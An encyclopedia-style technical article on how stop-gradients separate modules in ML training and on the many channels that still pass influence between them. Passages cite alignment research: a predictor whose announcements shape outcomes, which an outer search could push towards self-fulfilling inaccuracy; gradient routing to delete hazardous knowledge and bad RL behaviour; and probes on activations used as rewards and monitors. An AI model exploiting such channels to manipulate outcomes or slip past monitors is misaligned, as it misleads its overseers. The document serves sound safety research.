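# Gradient isolation and optimization isolation in machine learning systems

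## What a stop-gradient blocks and what it leaves open

Gradient isolation and optimization isolation are two degrees of separation between parts of a machine learning system. Many systems combine parts that learn from different signals. For example, one network might predict what a camera will show next, while another chooses actions based on those predictions. Engineers may want to prevent the second network's training from changing the first, so that the predictions keep matching what the camera shows and don't drift towards whatever makes the chosen actions score well. They usually do this with a stop-gradient, a single operation in the training code that blocks influence through derivatives. A system has gradient isolation when no influence passes through derivatives, and optimization isolation when none passes by any route. Optimization isolation is much harder to achieve because people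 also choose training data, settings and finished models, often based on how the whole system performs.

### Losses, gradients and the backward pass

A module is a part of a system with its own parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and usually its own objective, the quantity that its training improves. A loss is an objective that measures error, so lower is better. The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and changes each parameter by a small amount opposite in sign to its derivative. The learning rate sets the size of each step.

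A system with one adjustable number is enough to see most of what follows. Module A holds a single number $a$, and its loss is the mean squared distance from $a$ to its data. Half of the data points are 1 and half are 5, so

$$L_A(a) = \tfrac12 (a-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (a-5)^2 = (a-3)^2 + 4,$$

which is lowest at $a = 3$. The gradient is $2(a-3)$. From a start at $a = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes $a$ to 0.6 and the second to 1.08, and every later step closes another fifth of the remaining distance to 3.

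Module B reads $a$ and has the loss $L_B(a) = (a-1)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 1$. (In a real system B would have its own parameters, but they make no difference here.) If a programmer adds the two losses and runs gradient descent on the sum, the gradient for $a$ becomes $2(a-3) + 2(a-1)$ and $a$ settles at 2, halfway between the value that minimizes A's loss, 3, and the value that minimizes B's, 1.

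In a large network, the same thing happens through backpropagation. Software such as PyTorch or JAX first runs a forward pass, which computes the loss from the inputs. It then runs a backward pass through the same operations in reverse, using the chain rule to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter that contributed to it. The backward pass does not stop at module boundaries. If B's input came from A, the derivatives of B's loss pass through B into A, and training adjusts A's parameters to reduce a loss they were not meant to reduce.

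### The stop-gradient

A stop-gradient, called detaching in PyTorch, passes a value forward unchanged but passes no derivative backward. The documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, gives an example using the function x², which has value 9 and derivative 6 at x = 3. With a stop-gradient applied to x, the value is still 9 but the derivative is 0, because the software treats x as a constant when differentiating.

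Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, point out that a stop-gradient is not a mathematical function, since no function equals the identity everywhere and also has zero slope everywhere. They call it a notational convention. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, make the convention precise by writing the loss as $\mathcal{O}[\Theta_1, \Theta_2]$. The first argument replaces every ordinary occurrence of the parameters, and the second replaces every occurrence behind a stop-gradient. They set both arguments to the same parameters to get the loss value, and differentiate with respect to only the first to get the update.

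In the small system, a stop-gradient on the connection from A to B turns B's loss into $L_B(\mathrm{SG}(a))$. Its value at $a = 3$ is still 4, but its derivative with respect to $a$ is now zero. The gradient for $a$ is again $2(a-3)$, so $a$ goes to 3 and stays there. The displayed total loss at that point is $4 + 4 = 8$, although its minimum is still $5 + 1 = 6$, at $a = 2$. Someone who read only the loss formula would wrongly expect training to end at $a = 2$.

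Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, separate the two things in the same way for a working system. Their model reads a chain of mathematical reasoning and gives, for each step $i$, a probability $p_i$ that an error has occurred by then. A weighted average of these, $\hat p = \sum_i w_i p_i$, is the probability that the whole chain is wrong, and the weights $w_i$ themselves grow with the $p_i$, more sharply the smaller a temperature $\alpha$. Jia and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the weights. The forward prediction does not change, and neither do the expected loss and its minimizers. The derivative of $\hat p$ with respect to $p_i$ does change, from

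$$\frac{w_i}{\alpha}\,(\alpha + p_i - \hat p) \quad\text{to}\quad w_i .$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the first expression turns negative for any step whose probability is more than 0.2 below the average. Training on a faulty chain would then lower that step's error probability even if the error is there, reinforcing early mistakes about where the fault lies. The stop-gradient removes this term. In a comparison that changed nothing else, it raised the average F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) from 62.46 to 64.31. The algebra is better evidence here than the score, because this is one comparison on one base model and the gain on one of the four test sets was only 0.16 points.

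### Updates that follow no objective

In the two-module example, the remaining update is still the gradient of A's own loss. When the same parameters appear on both sides of a stop-gradient, the update may not be the gradient of any function. Shen and colleagues call the derivative with respect to only some occurrences of a model a semi-gradient, a term they borrow from Sutton and Barto's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

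Temporal-difference learning, the textbook case, estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. After each move, it nudges the old state's estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the new state's estimate. Both estimates come from the same parameters, but a stop-gradient around the target makes the update treat the target as fixed.

JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* gives a numerical example of this. The parameters are (0.1, −0.1, 0), the old state is (1, 2, −1), the new state is (2, 1, 0), and the reward is 1. Multiplying parameters by state features gives estimates of −0.1 for the old state and 0.1 for the new one, so the target is 1.1 and its gap from the old state's estimate is 1.2. The loss has the same value with or without the stop-gradient, but the updates differ. With the stop-gradient, the parameters change by (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Without it, they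 change by (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), so the first parameter moves in the opposite direction, partly because the plain gradient also closes the gap by lowering the new state's estimate.

No loss function has the first of these updates as its gradient. For any smooth function, the order of differentiation does not matter, so the first component of its gradient must change with the second parameter at the same rate as the second component changes with the first parameter. Each component of the temporal-difference update is the gap times a feature of the old state, and the gap changes with each parameter at a rate equal to the new feature minus the old one. The rate is therefore $1 \times (1-2) = -1$ for the first component and $2 \times (2-1) = 2$ for the second.

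The objection disappears in a special case. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) notes that the average update is an exact gradient when the sequence of states is reversible, meaning statistically the same backwards as forwards. In general, the best available interpretation is that each step descends a slightly different loss, with the target frozen at the current parameters, as described in *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019).

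An update that does not descend a fixed loss is not guaranteed to converge and may cycle instead. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that semi-gradient methods usually work well in practice, though less reliably than true gradient methods. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) claims the first proof that the final parameters converge for two-layer networks in an idealized infinite-width setting, but the regularization that ensures convergence also biases the learned values. Shen and colleagues study four training objectives for flow maps, which are networks that let an image generator finish in a few steps. All four objectives fail the symmetry check, yet the paper proves that they converge to the right answer, assuming unlimited model capacity and, for three of them, perfect pretraining.

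Sometimes training reaches the right answer only because of the stop-gradient. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) applies one of these objectives, MeanFlow, to a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.0. With the stop-gradient, training converges on those two values from every direction the paper plots. Without it, training moves past them and settles at a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.41.

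What each module is optimized for depends partly on the update rule, so it cannot be determined just by looking at the system's losses and noting which symbols are behind a stop-gradient.

### Two kinds of isolation

JAX's tutorial also mentions the use that concerns modules: a programmer may want one loss to affect only some of the parameters, because the others train on a different loss. Done thoroughly, this gives gradient isolation: no derivative of one module's objective reaches another module's parameters. Optimization isolation is the condition that one module's final parameters do not depend on another module's objective by any route. A rough way to picture the second is to swap B's loss for a different one, let everybody and everything involved carry on as they otherwise would, and see whether A comes out the same. (Turning that picture into a formal test takes some care.)

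To see how far apart the two conditions are, it helps to treat a whole training run as one function. Engstrom and colleagues' *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) does this, with the training set-up as input and the trained model as output. For module A, write

$$\theta_A = \mathcal{A}(\theta_0,\; L_A,\; D,\; h,\; T,\; R),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $L_A$ is A's own loss, $D$ is its data, $h$ stands for the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that stay outside the run's own updates), $T$ is the number of steps before stopping, and $R$ is the rule by which somebody kept this run and not another. B's loss is not on the list. That is what the stop-gradient achieves: inside the run, no update to A contains a derivative of $L_B$.

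But B can influence each item on the list in ways a stop-gradient does not block. The starting point may be a model that someone chose because it worked well with B. The data may include B's outputs, or examples that people selected for their effect on B. A's own loss may contain a reward that B computes, or a penalty whose weight a developer tuned while watching B's results.

For the one-number system the function fits on a line. With $m$ for the mean of the data and $\eta$ for the learning rate,

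$$a_T = m + (a_0 - m)(1 - 2\eta)^T .$$

In ordinary training, $m$ is 3, the run is long, and nobody consults B's loss, so $a$ ends at 3 whatever B's loss is. Now suppose a developer saves a copy of $a$ after every step and keeps the copy with the lowest B loss. From $a_0 = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, B's loss starts at 1, falls to 0.16 and then to 0.0064, and rises to about 0.215 after the third step. The developer keeps the second copy, where $a = 1.08$. If B's loss were $(a-5)^2$ instead, the developer would keep the last copy, where $a$ is close to 3.

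No derivative of B's loss reached $a$ in either case, so gradient isolation held, but optimization isolation still failed. Gradient isolation therefore does not imply optimization isolation. How badly optimization isolation fails depends on the run, because a channel such as this stopping rule can select only from what training produces. From $a_0 = 4$, $a$ goes straight down to 3 and never comes near 1, so the same rule could do no better than keep the final value.

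The updates inside one run make up the inner loop. The outer loop is any process, automatic or human, that uses the results of runs to decide what to train or keep next. The developer with the saved copies is a very small outer loop. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an automatic one. The inner steps update a model's parameters, and the outer steps adjust the weight of each training example to improve a separate target objective. The outer steps use a metagradient, which is the derivative of that target through the entire training run.

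A stop-gradient gives little protection against metagradients. According to JAX's documentation, the operator blocks derivatives at every level of nesting, so a metagradient of B's loss that passed through the original stop-gradient would be zero. But someone can still get a valid metagradient by evaluating B's loss again on the finished value of $a$ without the operator, and someone who only compares B's loss across finished runs does not need a derivative.

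Even within a single run, a stop-gradient has a limited effect. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model in which a stop-gradient blocks one loss's direct gradient through a set of weights. Those weights still change through the other losses and through parameters they share with the rest of the model.

### Why a search might undo a stop-gradient

Treutlein and Hudson give the most direct statement of the problem in the alignment literature (research on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend). They study a predictor whose announcements influence the thing it predicts. Suppose an event has probability $0.3 + 0.5p$ once the predictor has announced probability $p$, and the loss is squared error. Ordinary training on observed outcomes has a built-in stop-gradient, because it moves $p$ towards the outcomes without accounting for the effect of $p$ on them. It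 converges to $p = 0.6$, where the announcement matches the event's probability and the expected loss is 0.24. Announcing $p = 1$ would be less accurate, since the event would then have probability 0.8, but it would reduce the expected loss to 0.2.

Gradient training with the stop-gradient never finds this. Treutlein and Hudson, citing earlier work by Krueger and colleagues, worry that a hyperparameter search over learning algorithms might. If the search ranks algorithms by the loss they accumulate over an episode, it will favour those that arrive at announcements like $p = 1$, which reintroduces the influence that the stop-gradient blocked. This is a thought experiment, and it doesn't establish how strong the effect would be in a search of realistic size.

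Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) had raised the general form of the question. Demski discussed processes that optimize through one channel while ignoring another, and asked whether a selection process that ignores a side-channel could keep anything from exploiting that channel in the long run. His tentative answer was fairly reassuring. He expected selection to produce narrow optimization by default, because learning mostly happens in episodes, with feedback on each.

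For the inner loop this seems about right, because the gradient reflects only a parameter's effect on what the current update measures. But an outer loop's episodes are whole training runs. When the score at the end of a run includes B's loss, everything that happened to A during the run falls within the episode, and Demski's default gives no reason to expect the outer loop to ignore it. In the one-number system, the test for any such process is whether it moves $a$ away from 3 and towards 1.

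## Gradient-isolated modules in practice, and what still passes within one training run

Engineers cut gradients to save memory, to keep a new part from damaging a pretrained one, or to confine a capability to weights that can be deleted later. The designs in this section do these jobs fairly well by their developers' own measures. None of them provides optimization isolation, and their developers did not set out to achieve it. In each case the developers judged some choices about one module by the whole system's results, and in most of the designs one module's loss can also affect another module within a single run.

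### Training a deep network in separate pieces

Ordinary backpropagation keeps the intermediate results of every layer in memory until the backward pass gets to them. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, avoided this with a method called Greedy InfoMax. It splits a deep network into a stack of modules, puts a stop-gradient on the input to each module, and gives each module its own loss. For images, they split a standard 50-layer network into three modules and divided each picture into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches. Each module turns a patch $t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$. Its loss is low when $z_t$ helps to pick out the patch $k$ rows below from among 16 random ones:

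$$L = -\log \frac{f(z_{t+k}, z_t)}{\sum_j f(z_j, z_t)}, \qquad f(z_j, z_t) = \exp(z_j^\top W_k z_t).$$

Here $W_k$ is a matrix the module learns, and the sum runs over all candidate patches. The loss needs no labels. Löwe and colleagues then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on the last module's output to see how useful that output was.

The classifier reached 81.9% accuracy on the STL-10 image set, against 80.5% when the whole network was trained end to end with the same kind of loss. The end-to-end figure varied by about 3 points between runs, so the safest reading is that blocking the gradients did not reduce accuracy here. On speech recordings, it slightly reduced accuracy at identifying individual sounds, to 62.5% from 64.9%. The choice of local loss matters a great deal, though. When each module instead learned to predict image labels, accuracy was 65.2%, compared with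 71.4% for ordinary supervised training.

Löwe and colleagues also trained the modules one at a time, freezing each before starting the next. The first module's learning curves were the same as in the simultaneous run, as expected under gradient isolation, since the later modules' losses have no path back to the first. The later modules overfitted more, and final accuracy fell to 79.8%, perhaps because they no longer received noisy inputs from half-trained modules below them. Training one module at a time did save memory. The first module alone took 2.5 GB, compared with 7.0 GB for all three at once.

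Few of the reported choices depended on the final score. Löwe and colleagues tuned the classifier's learning rate on held-out labelled images, but the classifier sits after the frozen network and cannot change it. They took their speech settings from other researchers' earlier work on the end-to-end version, which has no gradient isolation. They built the individual modules without a component that summarizes earlier inputs, partly because preliminary results showed no benefit from it.

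Ye and Tang (2025), in *Learning without Global Backpropagation via Synergistic Information Distillation*, give the label to every module. In their design, a shared feature extractor processes the image, and a chain of modules then refines a "belief", which is a probability for each possible label. Module $i$ reads the features and the previous belief $p_{i-1}$, and outputs a new belief $p_i$. Its loss is

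$$L_i = \alpha\, D(p_i \,\|\, p_y) + (1-\alpha)\, D(p_i \,\|\, \mathrm{SG}(p_{i-1})),$$

where $p_y$ is the correct label and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term moves the belief towards the label and the second keeps it close to the previous module's belief. The lowest loss comes from a compromise in which $p_i$ is proportional to $p_{i-1}^{1-\alpha}\, p_y^{\alpha}$. Suppose there are two labels, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. (A target of exactly 1 would make the first term infinite for any less certain belief.) From an initial belief of 0.5, the first module's best output is 0.75 and the second's is about 0.84.

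Ye and Tang prove that the belief never moves further from the label as it passes down the chain, provided each module achieves a loss no higher than it would by passing its input on unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, their method reached 84.42% accuracy, against 84.32% for ordinary backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the main comparison gives 56.12% against 51.81%, but a second table for the same type of network gives 54.05% against 52.00%, so the gain is about four points or two, depending on the table. On two larger standard networks, the gain was a little over one point.

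The weight $\alpha$ appears in every module's loss, and Ye and Tang set it to 0.5 after comparing the complete pipeline's accuracy on validation data. The first module's objective therefore depends on how well the last module performed in earlier runs. The effect is probably small here, because accuracy stayed high for any $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Protecting a pretrained model from a new part

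Developers of robot-control systems often start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, and attach a smaller network that outputs motor commands. The new network starts from random weights, so its early gradients carry very little information about controlling a robot, and they can overwrite what the pretrained network has learned. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence handles this problem.

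The small network, which Driess and colleagues call the action expert, reads the pretrained backbone through attention. Each action expert token compares its own "query" with the backbone's "keys" to get a set of weights, then uses them to average the backbone's "values". Driess and colleagues put stop-gradients on both the keys and the values, and they arrange the attention so that the backbone never reads from the action expert.

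Driess and colleagues train the backbone to predict the next token, where the tokens include text and a compressed, discrete version of the robot's movements. Freezing the backbone would have been simpler, but the frozen version scored 0% on one of their tasks, because pretraining on images and text had not prepared it for controlling robots. The action expert learns the same movements as continuous values through flow matching, which trains it to turn random noise into a movement in small steps. They consider blocking the expert's gradients from the backbone sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Even with those gradients blocked, the backbone still trains for the same task on the same demonstrations.

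The company's earlier model, which had no cut, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform similarly at clearing a table. When putting objects into a drawer, versions without the cut were worse at following instructions. The cut was not always necessary, since the uncut version also followed instructions well when clearing tables once Driess and colleagues added general image and text data to its training. Their robot comparisons are small, with ten attempts per task for each model. On the public DROID benchmark, their model scored 0.55 and the earlier one 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

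Driess and colleagues compared most of their design choices by how well the finished robot performed. These included the stop-gradient itself, the extra image and text data, and the format in which the model receives the robot's joint positions. They also compared two ways of turning movements into tokens by how well the robot cleared a table, although the tokens serve only to train the backbone and the robot moves according to the action expert's output. They therefore used the expert's performance in judging what the backbone should learn to predict, even though none of the expert's gradients reached the backbone.

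### Making the cut depend on the training example

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cut the gradient for some training examples and not others. If a layer outputs $y$, their code replaces it with

$$m\,y + (1-m)\,\mathrm{SG}(y),$$

where the mask $m$ depends on the example. The value is $y$ whatever the mask, but the derivative is multiplied by $m$. Masks between 0 and 1 give partial cuts. In the one-number system, a mask of 0.25 on the connection from A to B would let through a quarter of B's gradient, and $a$ would settle at 2.6, between the 2 of joint training and the 3 of full isolation.

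In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They let the digits 0 to 4 update only the top half of the code and 5 to 9 only the bottom half. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone. With a separate decoder for each group of digits, its average error was 0.33 on the digits 0 to 4 and 0.07 on the digits 5 to 9, so the bottom half seemed to contain little information about the first group. But this separation depended on extra penalties that kept the codes small and uncorrelated. Without them, the errors were 0.09 and 0.08. Features learned from one set of digits were good enough to describe the other, even though no reconstruction gradient from that other set had reached them. Cutting gradients therefore controls which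 examples train a part of a network, but not necessarily what that part can represent.

The same team applied the method to language models. They confined the updates from 20 words related to virology to particular neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, then deleted those neurons. After repair training on general text and further training on two biology examples, the model's loss was still 0.182 higher than before on a set of hazardous biology texts, but only 0.032 higher on general text. In another model, they confined updates from the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state. Words such as "Oregon" and "Texas" also became associated with that number, although their updates had not been confined to it.

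Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the chosen region has learned something useful, it also contributes to predictions on related examples that nobody routed. This reduces the error on those examples, so the rest of the network gets a weaker gradient to learn the same thing. Suppose two numbers $u$ and $v$ have to add up to 3. If $u$ is already 3 and $v$ is 0, the error is zero, so $v$ stays at 0. Absorption is useful when the aim is to delete a capability, because it compensates for missing labels. But it also lets one region influence what the other learns, and a stop-gradient between them would not block this influence because it works through the prediction they share.

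Cloud and colleagues report that the performance of gradient routing is sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights. They found it hard to balance removing unwanted knowledge against keeping the rest, so anyone tuning the method has to check both. In the digit experiment, the reconstructions looked much less cleanly separated under settings other than the ones they presented.

Later work changed where the mask is applied. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compute all the gradients normally, then set some to zero just before the update. This confined biology to a small part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, but slowed the model's learning of everything else by about 6%. After they deleted that part, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost. A model that had never trained on biology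 articles needed 85 million, and one that had "unlearned" biology after ordinary training needed only 13 million. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to training with rewards. One removable set of added weights receives double-strength updates from answers that a detector flags as bad behaviour, and a second set receives none of those updates.

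### A second path around the cut

The simplest leak is a programming oversight. One module often uses another's output in two places, and if only one has a stop-gradient, gradient still flows through the other. In the one-number system, suppose the programmer writes B's loss as $(\mathrm{SG}(a)-1)(a-1)$. Its value is still $(a-1)^2$, so the loss curve looks normal, but half of B's gradient reaches $a$, which settles at about 2.33.

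Driess and colleagues needed two stop-gradients because blocking the gradient through the keys alone would have left a path through the values. The speech version of Greedy InfoMax also uses two. Its final module summarizes earlier outputs of the module below and predicts later ones, so those outputs serve as both input and prediction target, and Löwe and colleagues block the gradient in both places.

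In Synergistic Information Distillation, gradients could reach the previous module by two paths, because its belief $p_{i-1}$ appears in the second term of module $i$'s loss and is also an input to module $i$. Ye and Tang attribute the separation between modules to the stop-gradient in the loss, which blocks only the first path. The training procedure blocks the second by first running the whole chain with gradients switched off, storing every belief, and then giving each module a stored copy as its input. Implementing the loss formula without the stored copies would not isolate the modules.

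Shilov and colleagues found that in the 2024 version of gradient routing, examples meant to update only one region could still change weights outside it. A typical block in a language model multiplies its input by one matrix to get hidden values $h$, then multiplies those by a second matrix $W$ to get its output. A mask on the gradient at $h$ protects the first matrix but not $W$, because the backward pass computes the derivative for $W$ from the values of $h$ and the gradient at the block's output, without going through the mask. Masking the parameter gradients directly prevents this. In tests with a bilingual set of children's stories, it also removed the unwanted language more thoroughly and did less damage to the other one.

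### Parameters that several losses update

Sometimes the shared path is deliberate. In Ye and Tang's design, no module's loss reaches another module's parameters, but every module's loss updates the shared feature extractor. As with $a$ before the stop-gradient, training sums the gradients, and the extractor's parameters become a compromise between the losses. Every module reads the extractor's features, so each has to adapt to features that the other modules' losses helped to shape.

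Suppose module A in the example instead outputs $a + c$, where $c$ is a shared parameter, and A's loss is $(a + c - 3)^2$. Module B's loss is $(c-1)^2$, and both losses update $c$. Training ends at $c = 1$ and $a = 2$. If B's loss were $(c-5)^2$, training would end at $c = 5$ and $a = -2$. In both cases, B's loss has no gradient with respect to $a$ and A's loss falls to zero, but B's loss still determines the final value of $a$.

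Ye and Tang measured how much this sharing improves accuracy. When only the last module's loss updated the extractor, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 54.05% to 52.15%, and with a frozen extractor it fell to 49.80%. On CIFAR-10 the same changes lowered accuracy by about 0.6 and 1.5 points. They conclude that cooperation through the extractor is critical to the method. A developer who wanted stricter isolation would have to accept the lower accuracy or find another way to train the extractor. The sharing also weakens their guarantee about the chain of beliefs, which requires each module to improve on its own input, because an extractor update that helps most modules can hurt one of them.

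The successors to gradient routing vary in how much they leave shared. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with two languages, text in both languages updated the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* freezes the embeddings, the attention layers and other shared parts, so that hazardous and general text update different subnetworks. But both kinds of text still update the routers, which select the subnetworks that process each token. Hazardous text can therefore change which general text each ordinary subnetwork learns from.

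Modules can also share a penalty in the loss. In the digit experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the gradient of the reconstruction error. The penalties on the code acted on both halves of it for every digit, so the halves were not fully gradient-isolated. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* avoids this by masking the whole gradient, including the part from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

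### Shared normalization statistics

Two modules can also influence each other through statistics that the training code computes over both. Batch normalization, a common layer in image networks, takes a batch of values, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains only two values, 1 and 5, both from A. They become −1 and +1. If the batch also contains two values from B, both 9, the mean rises to 6 and A's values become about −1.51 and −0.30. If training changes both of B's values to 3, A's become about −1.41 and +1.41.

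B's loss changes B, which changes A's inputs through the shared mean and standard deviation. A stop-gradient on these statistics would not prevent this, because their values would still affect A's inputs. Normalizing each module's values separately does prevent it. Löwe and colleagues used no batch normalization in their image experiments, so this leak cannot have affected those results.

Reward-based training often has a similar step. Many algorithms replace an answer's raw reward with its "advantage", which measures how much better the answer did than expected. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* builds on GRPO, which usually sets the expected reward to the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The paper's method can route each answer's gradient separately because it holds the advantages fixed during the update. With group averages, however,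 an answer can still affect the others even when its own gradient is masked. If it earns a high reward through bad behaviour, it raises the average and so lowers the advantages of the honest answers in its group.

### Gradient clipping

Many training programs clip gradients to avoid sudden large steps. If the norm of the gradient (its overall length) exceeds a limit, the program scales the whole gradient down to that limit. It usually computes one norm over all the parameters, whichever module they belong to. Give module B a parameter of its own, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two modules. With a limit of 1, module A's gradient becomes

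$$g_A \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{g_A^2 + g_B^2}}\right).$$

At $a = 2.7$, the size of A's gradient is 0.6. If the size of B's is 0.8, the joint norm is exactly 1 and the program clips nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, $a$ moves by 0.06, to 2.76. If B's gradient rises to 8 while A and its data stay the same, the joint norm is about 8.02 and clipping shrinks A's gradient to about 0.075, so $a$ moves only to 2.7075.

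Under plain gradient descent, clipping can shorten A's step but doesn't change its direction, because it shrinks every component of A's gradient by the same factor. If A trains on its full data set at every step, it still moves toward $a = 3$, and the only risk is that the run ends before it gets there.

With small batches, clipping can also change the final value. Suppose each step uses a single data point, the limit is 10, and B's gradient is 80 when the data point is 5 and close to zero when it is 1. Clipping then divides A's steps towards 5 by about eight and leaves its steps towards 1 unchanged, so $a$ hovers around 1.44 instead of 3. If B's gradient were large on the 1s instead, $a$ would hover around 4.56. B's loss has a large effect on A here, which depends on which examples give B large gradients, but it doesn't steer A towards anything that would reduce B's loss.

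The effect of clipping also depends on the optimizer. Löwe and colleagues, Ye and Tang, and Cloud and colleagues all used Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. If clipping shrinks A's gradient by the same factor at every step, the factor cancels and A moves about as far as it would without clipping. But if B's gradient spikes occasionally, clipping shrinks A's gradient more on those steps. This changes how much each of A's recent gradients counts in the average, so when A has several parameters, the direction of its step can change too.

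Driess and colleagues point out that their cut lets them set the weight of the action expert's loss to 1, because that loss now trains a separate set of parameters. Joint clipping would weaken this argument, because a heavier weight would increase the expert's gradient, which could shrink the backbone's steps. Driess and colleagues do not report whether they clip gradients. Clipping each module separately avoids the problem, because A's gradient of 0.6 is then below the limit whatever B's gradient is.

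### Stopping and learning-rate rules

Training programs often stop when the loss no longer improves. If the rule uses the total loss, B's loss can determine when A stops learning. In the one-number system with a stop-gradient, the displayed total is still lowest at $a = 2$, where it equals 6. Starting from $a = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, $a$ reaches 2.02 on the fifth step, and the total falls to 6.001. On the sixth step, $a$ rises to 2.21 and the total rises to 6.09. A program that stops at the first increase and keeps the best version returns $a = 2.02$, almost the same value that joint training without the stop-gradient would reach.

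A rule that lowers the learning rate can do nearly the same. Suppose the program divides the learning rate by 10 each time the total fails to reach a new low. After the sixth step, every move towards 3 raises the total, so the program keeps cutting the rate. The steps become so small that $a$ gets stuck at about 2.23.

Both rules are harmless if $a$ starts at 4, because the total then falls all the way to $a = 3$, so the leak is hard to find by testing a single run. It is easy to avoid by fixing the schedule in advance or by letting each module's rule depend only on that module's loss. Löwe and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and trained for 300 passes through the images, and Ye and Tang lowered theirs on a preset curve over 100 passes, so neither schedule responded to any module's loss.

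## Rewards computed by a module that receives no gradient

Reinforcement learning can train one module on rewards computed by another without passing a gradient between them. The first module produces an output, an evaluator gives it a reward, and training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. The evaluator can be a person, a program or another neural network. Training uses only the reward's value, so putting a stop-gradient around the evaluator does not reduce its influence on the module being trained.

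### A gradient from rewards alone

Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a module with parameters $\theta$ produces the output $y$, and $R(y)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)R(y)$ over all possible outputs. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

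The middle step uses the fact that the derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. The last expression is an average over the module's own outputs, so a program can estimate it by sampling some outputs, scoring them, and multiplying each reward by the derivative of that output's log-probability. This is the score-function estimator, and the training algorithm built on it is called REINFORCE. (The "score function" is statisticians' name for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ and has nothing to do with the evaluator's score.)

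The formula never differentiates $R$, so the reward does not need to have a derivative. *ARCA* (2026) considers language-model training in which the reward comes from an external check, such as the share of unit tests that a piece of code passes.

Using the estimator in the one-number system requires some randomness in module A. Suppose A outputs $y$, which is $a$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Module B is now a fixed evaluator with reward $R(y) = -(y-1)^2$. The derivative of the log-probability of $y$ with respect to $a$ is $y - a$. At $a = 3$, two typical outputs are 2 and 4, with rewards −1 and −9. Multiplying each reward by its $y - a$ gives 1 and −9, which average to −4. The exact derivative of the expected reward, $-2(a-1)$, is also −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, $a$ moves from 3 to 2.6.

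If A trains on this reward alone, $a$ goes to 1 on average. If A also trains on its own loss, $a$ settles around 2, as it did under joint training without the stop-gradient. The code has no gradient path from B to A, but the average update is the same as if there were one.

The estimates are noisy. In the example, the output 2 on its own would have pushed $a$ up, away from 1. As *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the expected reward. This doesn't bias the result, because probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. In the example, the expected reward is −5. Subtracting it changes the two rewards to 4 and −4, and both outputs then give an estimate of −4. Evolution strategies, covered in a later section, use the same formula but add the noise to the parameters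 instead of the outputs.

### Attached, detached and frozen evaluators

The derivation assumed that the reward for a given output does not depend on $\theta$. That assumption fails when the evaluator reads the module's own internal state. Developers can, for instance, train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) and estimates whether some property is present, such as a false claim. If they then use the probe's score $s_\theta(y)$ as a reward, the gradient has two parts. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give a version for long texts that simplifies to

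$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes which texts the model writes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{changes the score of a given text}}.$$

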